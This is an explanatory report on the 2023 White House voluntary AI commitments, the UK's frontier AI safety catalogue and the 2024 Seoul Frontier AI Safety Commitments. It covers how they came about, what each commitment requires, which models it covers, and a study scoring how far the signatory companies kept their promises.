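# Government lists of frontier AI safety practices and voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2024

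## What the three documents were and how they came about

In 2023 and 2024, governments published three documents on how the companies that build the most capable AI systems should develop them safely. The White House published a set of voluntary commitments in July 2023. The UK government followed in October 2023 with a catalogue called "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety", and in May 2024 the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each document is largely a list of practices, such as testing a model before release or guarding it against theft. None is a law, and all three rely on the companies to carry out the practices.

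| Document | Issuer | Date | Addressees | Form | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | US government | 21 July 2023 | Seven US companies at first | Promises by the companies | 8 commitments |
| Emerging processes for frontier AI safety | UK government | 27 October 2023 | Companies at the frontier of AI | Catalogue of options | 9 processes, 42 practices |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korean governments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies worldwide | Promises by the companies | 3 outcomes, 8 numbered paragraphs |

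A voluntary commitment here means a public promise, not enforced by any law, that a company makes to a government. A signatory is a company that has publicly agreed to a set of these commitments. The UK government's catalogue, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), has no signatories because nobody had to agree to it. It describes itself as a "potential menu" and tells readers not to treat it as policy. The other two documents gained signatories over time. Eight more companies joined the American list on 12 September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the official page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further additions in February 2025.

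The three lists overlap considerably. Six of the nine processes in the UK catalogue come from the White House commitments of July 2023, which the Seoul signatories reaffirmed before adding new ones.

### Why governments turned to lists in 2023

OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had more than a million users within five days (TIME, *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023*, 2023). In March 2023 the company released GPT-4, a more capable model. That same month Elon Musk and other technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training new large language models (Axios, *Six months in, ChatGPT still mesmerizes and dismays*, 2023). About two months later the heads of the leading AI companies signed a short statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

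Governments had very little law they could use. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and Margrethe Vestager, the EU's technology chief, told reporters in May 2023 that it would take effect in two and a half to three years at best. "That is obviously way too late," she said in Blenkinsop's *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*, and she wanted a voluntary code in the meantime. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, gave much the same reason in Science Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT*, saying there is almost always a gap between when a technology starts to affect people and when governments work out how to regulate it.

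Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of several AI companies at the White House on 4 May 2023, and the voluntary commitments came out eleven weeks later. In *Starting With Private Sector Commitments*, a statement from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro and Omaar (2023) praised the use of voluntary commitments because governments and companies can write and revise them much faster than laws.

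The US government presented its list as a stopgap. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, described the commitments as an immediate measure ahead of a longer push for legislation in Congress. In remarks the White House published, President Biden called them "a promising step" and said that managing the risk would require new laws, regulations and oversight. According to the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intend to keep their promises until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force. Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, but many of its provisions were instructions for government departments to write guidance or reports, so TIME expected its full effect to take a while.

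The British government was more reluctant to legislate. Rishi Sunak said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the UK would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this view was too bleak and ignored much research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks.

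Mittelstadt's reply is strongest for harms like discrimination, which researchers had studied for years. But if nobody understands the technology well enough to write a law about it, as Sunak argued, it is also hard to see how anybody understands it well enough to write an adequate list of safety practices. Mistakes in a list matter less, though, because nobody goes to court over a bad item and the government can change it next year. The UK catalogue said it would need regular updating.

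### The summits at Bletchley and Seoul

Two of the three documents belong to a series of international meetings that the UK started. The first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and the organisers planned for around 100 participants. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) sets out the two kinds of risk they concentrated on, which were misuse, such as a criminal using AI to prepare a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other international forums and national governments. One of the summit's five objectives was to identify measures that individual organisations should take, and the UK published its catalogue five days before the meeting to inform that discussion.

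The summit's best-known product is the Bletchley Declaration, agreed to by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that people did not fully understand what those models could do. They assigned developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to match, and they agreed to meet again in 2024.

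In the declaration, rival governments described the problem in the same words. It only encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and imposed no duty on any company.

A week after the summit, the ministerial statement *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023) reported that participating companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The UK also launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body to carry out such testing and research, and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the state of the science.

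The UK and South Korea jointly hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met on the second. The companies made their commitments on the first day, and the UK government announced them in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on severe risks that contains risk thresholds and the measures tied to them. A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, fixed in advance, at which the company must act or stop. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks.

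Governments made separate agreements. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a general statement of cooperation, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to work on their own shared risk thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, their examples of severe risk included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. China joined the discussions but is not listed as a signatory of the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed the company commitments.

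### The basic terms

All three documents are about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. What counts as frontier therefore changes as the technology improves, and the documents define it slightly differently. The UK catalogue includes models that match the best existing ones. The American commitments, where they mention particular models, cover only those more powerful overall than anything then released, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Read strictly, that excludes the models that had worried people in the spring of 2023. The Seoul definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), follows the British wording but refers to "models or systems", where a system can include the software around a model.

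Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so all three lists include measures for companies to protect them.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a user fix a failed attempt at a biological weapon. Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a model to find its failures. The UK government treats evaluation and red-teaming as separate methods, since evaluations can give numbers that other people can reproduce, while a red team takes an adversary's point of view. The White House counts red-teaming as one kind of evaluation. The UK catalogue uses "controllability" for what most researchers call alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

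### What the experts agreed on

By the spring of 2023, many of the practices on these lists already had names and supporters. The best record of this is a survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. The researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 experts in AI safety and governance from AI companies, universities and civil society, and received 51 responses between 26 April and 8 May. They acknowledged that their selection was probably biased towards experts they already knew.

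Each respondent saw up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or beat human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs. Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or said they did not know.

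On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a given practice and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean score across all 50 practices was 1.39. Agreement reached 98% for seven practices, including risk assessment before release, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party model audits, and red-teaming. Only one practice lacked majority agreement, that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, and the average answer was still mildly positive. Respondents disagreed most often with the idea that labs should not release models much more capable than any existing ones, but only 16.2% opposed it. Respondents proposed another 50 practices when asked what was missing.

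This is good evidence that a well-informed group wanted companies to do these things, but much weaker evidence that companies could do them, because the survey did not cover feasibility. For example, someone could strongly agree that labs should implement state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques, a statement that scored 1.7, while thinking that those techniques do not work. The statement that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities" scored 1.6, but to act on it, a company needs a test that reliably finds such capabilities and some way to decide what counts as sufficiently dangerous.

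Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and they described the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice as still open to debate. They also could not tell whether a low score meant that a practice was a bad idea or merely impractical.

The scores may still carry a little information about feasibility. Respondents from the labs, who would have to do the work, agreed more on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), and one might expect them to object to practices they thought impossible. There was also direct proof that a company could at least attempt a few of the practices. For example, OpenAI had commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test GPT-4 for risky behaviour before releasing it. But the groups were small (25 people from labs and 13 from each of the others), agreeing carried no obligation, and the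 median respondent finished the survey in 11 minutes, which is too short to work out how to audit a frontier model.

### Adoption gaps and knowledge gaps

The researchers also held a workshop, where they asked what stood in the way of good practice. One participant proposed separating obstacles to identifying best practices from obstacles to spreading them. Obstacles to identifying them included the lack of criteria for judging model audits and the speed at which the field changes. Obstacles to spreading them included competition between companies and the fear that written records of a risk would be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

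A similar distinction applies to shortfalls in safety. An adoption gap exists when companies do not do what is already known to help, and a knowledge gap exists when nobody yet knows a method that works. In a hospital, nurses who skip washing their hands between patients create an adoption gap, because some patients will catch infections that everyone knows how to prevent. The lack of a cure for the common cold is a knowledge gap. A notice can do a lot to get staff to wash their hands, but it cannot give them a cure for colds, even if they all sign it.

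Items in a list of practices can be short because the people reading them already know how to carry them out, and outsiders can check whether they have. A list that many companies accept at once may also ease one of the obstacles from the workshop, that a company might give up profit for safety only if its competitors do the same. It helps less with legal liability, which promises don't change.

Both the American and British lists include research to fill gaps in knowledge, but a company can keep a promise to do research without finding anything. Some of the missing knowledge was basic. For example, workshop participants wanted to know how to design a falsifiable test of whether an AI system is aligned.

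All three documents acknowledge that the science was unfinished. The White House text calls evaluation and red-teaming "an open area of scientific inquiry". The UK government warned that some measures in its catalogue might prove technically infeasible, and the Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach as the science evolves.

Many items involve both gaps, which makes them hard to judge from the wording alone. A company that runs no dangerous-capability evaluations has an adoption gap, and a list may well lead it to start. But the UK government noted in the same catalogue that it remained unclear how reliable or predictive current evaluation methods were, so the company could follow the list, have its model pass, and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

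## The White House commitments of July 2023

### How the text came about

At the meeting on 4 May 2023, the Biden administration gave the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet a month to suggest rules for their own industry. The office of Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, then worked with the companies on a document listing what they might agree to. This account comes from *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a late 2023 profile for which Reed gave two interviews.

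The companies gave the White House most of the credit for the commitments. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* says the administration "crafted" them, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* describes a process "coordinated by the White House". In Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push* (2023), White House aides described months of intensive lobbying behind the scenes. The White House said officials also consulted 20 foreign governments and held a separate meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request.

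These accounts do not clearly show who proposed which item. But all seven companies had to accept the same text, so the most reluctant could hold down the standard for the rest. A New York Times report, which also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, described the rules as "largely the lowest common denominator".

At least one provision seems to have become narrower late in the drafting. In the week of the announcement, Gulf News carried a report on a draft that covered the most powerful existing models as well as more capable future ones, but the promises about particular models in the final text cover only the future ones. The reporters paraphrased the draft, so they may have misread it.

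### The eight commitments

The White House grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust. Each commitment has a heading that starts with a verb, followed by at least a paragraph of detail. The verb matters mainly because it affects whether an outsider could tell that a company had broken its word. An outsider can check whether a company has published a report, but would struggle to show that it had not worked towards a goal, since almost any activity counts as doing so.

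| Commitment | Opening words | Applies only to models in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | "Commit to" | Yes |
| 2. Information sharing | "Work toward" | No |
| 3. Security of model weights | "Invest in" | Yes |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | "Incent" | Yes |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | "Develop and deploy" | Yes |
| 6. Public reports on models | "Publicly report" | Yes |
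| 7. Research on societal risks | "Prioritize" | No |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | "Develop and deploy" | No |

The red-teaming commitment is the most detailed. For every major public release of a new model within scope, companies promise testing by their own staff and by outsiders, with significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
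- what a model can do when connected to tools or physical systems
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

The companies set no minimum amount of testing and did not promise any particular response to a bad result. Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out the second omission soon after the announcement, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. They could not tell, for example, whether senior managers had to see the findings before deciding on a release. A company that found its model helps people make weapons could release it anyway without breaking the literal terms of this commitment.

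The heading on information sharing uses the weakest verb on the list, "work toward", but the text under it is firmer and commits companies to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Four of the seven companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the Frontier Model Forum within five days. Under the commitment, such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new dangers, so companies don't have to tell it anything specific.

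The companies promised to "invest in" security but named no sum. They also agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff who need it, to store the weights securely, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. The standard for that programme is the protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets. This is reasonable if those secrets are well guarded, but a company with poor security can meet the standard by protecting its weights equally poorly.

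The security promise also does not address companies that publish their weights on purpose. In the accompanying fact sheet, the White House wrote that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called that line a "gaping hole" in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Meta had released the weights of its language model Llama 2 a few days earlier, and a version without safeguards appeared online one day after that release.

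To encourage outsiders to report flaws, companies offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to their existing bug bounty programmes. Outsiders can easily check whether such a programme exists. But the companies promised only to encourage reports, not to fix the flaws within any set time. Michael Depp noted in the same CNAS commentary that they often couldn't fix flaws in openly released models, because each user would have to patch their own copy, and that a careless report might alert attackers first.

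The fifth commitment called for technology that did not yet work well. Companies agreed to mark AI-generated audio and images, either with a watermark (a signal in the content itself) or with provenance data that records where the content came from, and to offer a tool for checking whether their own system made a given item. Despite the strong wording "develop and deploy", the promise applies only to systems launched after the company has developed its watermark, and there is no deadline for developing one. It also leaves out text, which was the main output of the most powerful systems at the time. Caleb Withers, also at CNAS, warned that people can generally defeat watermarks by editing the content.

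For each significant new release in scope, companies promise to publish a report on the model's limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of safety tests. They may withhold results about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose, and each company judges for itself which results those are. Outsiders still depend heavily on this commitment because it is the only one of the eight under which companies agreed to publish information about their conduct (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

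The last two commitments are the hardest to break. In the seventh, the companies agree to "prioritize" research on societal risks, but they don't specify what it should take priority over. They also "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, protecting children and advancing privacy. In the eighth, they agree to develop AI, support work on problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer, and help train students and workers. These may be worthwhile activities, but they are out of place in a list of safeguards.

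Wang and colleagues later tried to turn the eight commitments into yes-or-no questions and produced 30. They found that the wording was often too vague to determine what would count as keeping a commitment.

### Which models the promises covered

The reach of five of the eight commitments depends on the scope clause. In July 2023 the clause covered new models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of September 2023, written for the second group of signatories, instead compares a new model with the most advanced one the same company has produced.

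Suppose Meta's best model is Llama 2, and its next model is stronger than Llama 2 but weaker than GPT-4. Under the July wording, the new model is out of scope, so Meta would not have to red-team it, protect its weights before release, offer bounties for finding its flaws, mark the images it generates or publish a report on it. Under the September wording, all five commitments apply because the model is Meta's best so far. Without the change, companies well behind OpenAI could have signed up to these commitments and had no obligations under them for years.

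The September wording can also be looser than the July wording. It refers to the best model a company has "produced", while the July examples are models already "released". If a company keeps its strongest model for internal use and sells a smaller version that is still better than any other released model, the smaller version is in scope under the July wording but out of scope under a literal reading of the September one.

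Both versions also use the word "current" without giving a date. If it means current at signing, the July text covers every later model better than GPT-4, even if such models are common by the time it is released. If it means current at release, the text covers only models better than any that already exist, and a company that never releases one has no obligations under these five commitments. The list of named models suggests the first reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

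CNAS fellow Tim Fist thought that, because of the word "overall", the commitments would probably not apply to specialised systems, which lack the breadth of GPT-4. Yet some of these systems are plainly dangerous. Researchers had already reversed an AI drug-discovery tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. The commitments include testing for chemical weapons risks, but they would not cover a tool like that one.

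Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected to the threshold in a letter to the president three days after the announcement. Warner (2023) wrote that less capable models can also be misused, and may be misused most often because more people use them. He wanted the administration to extend the commitments to these models, and he noted that capable open-source models would benefit from similar commitments before release.

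There is a decent practical case for the narrower scope. Fist pointed out that the seven July companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build a frontier model, while so many organisations can build specialised systems that getting promises from all of them would be nearly impossible. A threshold at the frontier also makes sense for new dangers, which are most likely to appear first in the most capable model, but much less sense for bias or fake images, which existing models could already produce.

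The September text also adds qualifications. Companies give attention to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", their red-teaming and information sharing have to be consistent with privacy laws and contracts, and their responsibilities vary with their role in developing AI. Neither text states whether the original seven companies should follow the new wording.

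### Who signed

Companies signed in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. Apple was the sixteenth and last. The White House announced Apple's signature on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

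Some of the later signatories may have responded to pressure from Senator Warner. In August 2023 he wrote to six companies that had not signed, asking about their plans for security and transparency (Office of Senator Warner, 2023). Scale AI and Stability AI signed the following month, and Apple signed in 2024. Midjourney, Mistral AI and Databricks never did. But the White House was also recruiting companies at the time, so it is hard to say how much the letters mattered.

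As more companies signed, the list also suited some of them less well. Several of the sixteen largely do not develop their own models, and Wang and colleagues questioned whether it made sense for such companies to promise tighter security for model weights.

### What the companies were already doing

Experts told the New York Times that the companies' practices already reflected the commitments. Microsoft (2023) likewise promised to "continue" red-teaming its systems before release, and OpenAI promised to "continue to pilot and refine" its governance practices. Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, assumed that all seven companies tested their products before release and thought the new part was the use of outside testers (Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House*). Companies also had a strong commercial reason to protect model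 weights, since training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars. The article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* judged every item except watermarking relatively easy to fulfil.

Even the commitment to outside testing was open to interpretation. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told Bloomberg Government that companies "can't grade their own homework". Microsoft promised that its high-risk systems would be red-teamed by experts "independent of the product teams building those systems", a description that would include Microsoft employees from other departments.

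The administration didn't dispute that some of this was existing practice. An official told reporters that some companies, including OpenAI, already used red teams, and that the purpose was to get all of them to do so while also "pushing the envelope" (Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023)). The commitments were largely meant to spread existing practices to more companies. On that view, it doesn't matter that OpenAI already did most of what it promised, provided that the other companies did less. A public promise also gives a company more to lose if it quietly drops a practice when money gets tight. But this defence applies only to practices that at least one company had already worked out, and a few of the promises went beyond those.

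### Where the science was missing

In the red-teaming commitment, companies acknowledge that robust red-teaming is "essential", and the next sentence states that the science of testing was unfinished. The companies promise both to carry out the tests and to improve them. Withers described the limits of testing more bluntly in the CNAS commentary, writing that there was no straightforward way to find the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. The bounty commitment is also based on the assumption that systems may still have weaknesses after robust red-teaming.

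The commitments name two areas of research: interpretability, which studies a model's internals to work out how it reaches its decisions, and robustness against misuse, which makes it hard for users to get around a model's safeguards with prompts. Companies "commit to advancing ongoing research" in both. The text sets no budget or target, so a company could keep this promise with a handful of researchers, though it would be unfair to demand a target for discoveries.

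The commitments do not list alignment as a separate item or use the word. The closest items are testing whether a model can copy itself, bounties for "unsafe behaviors", and interpretability research, which might one day show what a model is aiming at. None of these requires a company to show that its model behaves as intended. The copying test, for instance, measures what a model can do, and a model could pass or fail it whatever its aims. Robustness against misuse concerns users who intend harm, which is a different problem from a model that misbehaves with users who don't.

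One explanation for the omission of alignment is that nobody had a reliable procedure for aligning a model that a company could promise to follow, whereas companies already knew how to hire outside testers. But the White House included watermarking even though methods for it were lacking, and it could have included a promise to research alignment, as it did for interpretability. The officials' priorities probably mattered as well. When Zients described the main danger zones in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), he named national security, including biosecurity and cyberattacks, and consumer harms such as scams and discrimination. He did not mention loss of control over AI systems.

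### First reactions

Most outside experts welcomed the commitments and wanted more. Scharre called them "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. Fist thought they deserved applause but wanted companies to have a way to prove they had kept their commitments, especially on security, where meeting a commitment on paper can be very different from meeting it well enough. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wrote that voluntary commitments were "not enough" for big technology companies and noted that the White House had given no way to hold them to account (EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023)). Bloomberg Government observed that companies had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them.

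Others objected to who had been involved. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, said in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that corporate leaders should join the conversation but "should not be leading" it. The administration had also held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, but they did not negotiate or sign the text, as the companies did. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, worried in the same report that established firms could shape the rules to suit themselves while newcomers had no say. This seems a greater risk for future laws than for these commitments, which were voluntary and, in the July version, mostly did not apply to smaller companies' models.

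Members of Congress reacted politely but sceptically. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the list a sound start but "unspecific & voluntary", and senators Ed Markey and Amy Klobuchar said Congress still had to act. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) traced this wariness to the previous eight years of debate over social media. Lawmakers had repeatedly proposed rules on political advertising, online privacy and content moderation, companies had promised to regulate themselves, and the bills had died. James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said many technology companies had a history of not keeping such pledges, O'Brien and Miller reported.

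The main disagreement was about whether the commitments would make a law more or less likely. If they led to one, their vagueness was a minor fault that Congress could correct. But if they reduced the pressure on Congress to act, the public might be worse off than with no agreement. Ee and O'Brien thought both outcomes were possible. Not all the companies resisted regulation in public, and Microsoft called for a licensing system for highly capable models the day the commitments were announced. But the companies also had an obvious interest in showing that they could police themselves.

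The administration replied that it, too, saw the list as a stopgap until binding rules followed. Zients told Axios that legislation was needed to hold companies accountable and to make the measures last. When critics called the list toothless, officials replied that it was what they could get in a month. That October, Biden signed an executive order that was supposed to build on the commitments. A later administration rescinded the order, but Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had undone the voluntary commitments.

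## Whether companies kept the White House commitments

The White House did not set up a system to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, consider this the commitments' key design flaw. Outsiders could check whether companies had kept their word by reading what they published, asking them, or testing them. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, scoring all sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed by 31 December 2024.

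### How the scoring worked

The researchers based each of their 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, on a phrase in the commitments. The commitment on public reports became seven indicators, for example, because it lists several things a report should contain. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

A company passed an indicator only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. The researchers read blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for documents they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model at the end of 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

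Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, though random scoring would have produced agreement about half the time, since about half of the final scores are passes. All four authors discussed the other 117 cases until they reached a decision. They thought the vague wording of the commitments was a major cause of the disagreements.

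Some of the final scores still depend on fine judgements. Google passed the indicator for reporting its model's limitations because of a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere passed because it listed the languages its model supports. OpenAI's report on o1 described several safety problems, but the company failed because the researchers did not find the account comprehensive. A difference of one or two passes between companies therefore means very little.

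### The overall results

OpenAI came first and Apple last, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Company | Signed | Passes out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 20 each | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53.3% |
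| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 each | 50.0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43.3% |
| Adobe, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 each | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13.3% |

These counts come from the score sheets that Wang and colleagues released, which include a reason for every decision. The percentages in their paper do not always match the score sheets. The text of the long version gives Microsoft 83.3%, ten percentage points more than its passes add up to. The shorter conference version corrects this but gives Palantir three fewer passes than the score sheets do. The average is 52% in one abstract and 54% in the other, while the score sheets contain 255 passes out of 480, or 53.1%. These discrepancies hardly affect the general result that the average company had published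 evidence for about half of what it promised.

The researchers highlight that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with an average score of 74.4%. They also highlight that the companies that signed in July 2023 scored much higher on average (69.0%) than those that signed in September (about 44%). These findings largely overlap because the July group consists of those six companies and Inflection. Inflection scored less than the average September signatory, so signing early does not seem to have made a company more diligent.

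Forum membership also directly gave each company two passes, because the researchers accepted it as evidence of sharing information with other companies. The six would still be well ahead without those passes. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better, which would not be surprising, since the White House had worked out the text with those companies.

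### Watermarks and model weights

The companies' results varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Passes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |
| 2. Information sharing | 33 of 64 | 51.6% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 8 or 11 of 48 | 16.7% or 22.9% |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 11 of 32 | 34.4% |
| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | 59 of 64 | 92.2% |
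| 6. Public reports on models | 72 of 112 | 64.3% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 35 of 64 | 54.7% |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |

Companies surprisingly did best on watermarking, a commitment that called for technology that did not yet work well. One reason is that the flagship models of half the companies (Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) produced no audio or images, so Wang and colleagues gave each of these companies all four passes by default. These passes counted toward the average even though the companies had done nothing to earn them. Amazon also received one pass by default, for audio, because its Nova models did not generate any.

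Without those 33 passes, companies earned 26 of a possible 31, or 83.9%, which is still the best result of the eight. Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI passed every indicator, while Apple failed them all because it had only announced plans to label its images. The commitment asked for "robust" mechanisms, but the scores don't measure robustness. A company could pass by putting a watermark or provenance system into use, even if the mark didn't survive editing.

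The average for weight security is lower, and the conference version gives it as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the body. The three indicators were security practices specific to model weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two, Amazon and Google each passed one, and the text reports that the other eleven companies passed none. That makes 8 passes out of a possible 48, or 16.7%, which is consistent with the abstract's figure.

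The higher figure, 22.9% (11 out of 48), includes three passes for Palantir. The score sheets give Palantir these passes by default because it does not develop frontier models, but the text lists it among the eleven companies that scored zero. The researchers also write that no company received full marks on this commitment, which fits the 16.7% figure but would be false if Palantir's default passes counted. Leaving Palantir out is probably fairest and gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8%.

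Companies received 36 passes by default, 33 for watermarking and three for weight security. Counting only the promises that applied to each company lowers the overall average from 53.1% to 49.3%.

Companies have a good reason to withhold details of their security, which could help a thief. The researchers acknowledge this but note that at least one company passed each indicator, so some disclosure must be possible. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had an insider risk programme without giving details that would help someone evade it. Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but offered no evidence that it had begun. IBM and Nvidia sold security services to customers but did not clearly state that they used them to protect their own models.

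The information-sharing score also overstates the companies' performance. All sixteen companies passed the indicator for joining a forum because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

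### Testing models and publishing the results

Seven companies passed the indicator for internal red-teaming and eight passed the one for external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they covered every risk named in the commitment. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, or what the models could do when connected to other tools. Microsoft's testing framework also left out self-copying.

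In July 2024 the newsletter Transformer had reported the same gap at Microsoft and Meta, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which might be a precursor. This is a reasonable approach to testing, since a model that cannot break into a computer would find it harder to install itself there, but the commitment Meta signed lists self-replication separately.

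The eight passes for outside testing are weaker evidence than they seem, because Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned theirs only by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge in 2023. That event cannot have tested the flagship models on which the researchers judged Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI, because those models were released in 2024. IBM hired an outside company to test its model but failed the indicator because it gave too few details. Amazon failed because the researchers found no relevant evidence of outside testing, although another line of its score sheet records that Amazon reported using external red-teaming. A stricter or more lenient scorer could change several of these results.

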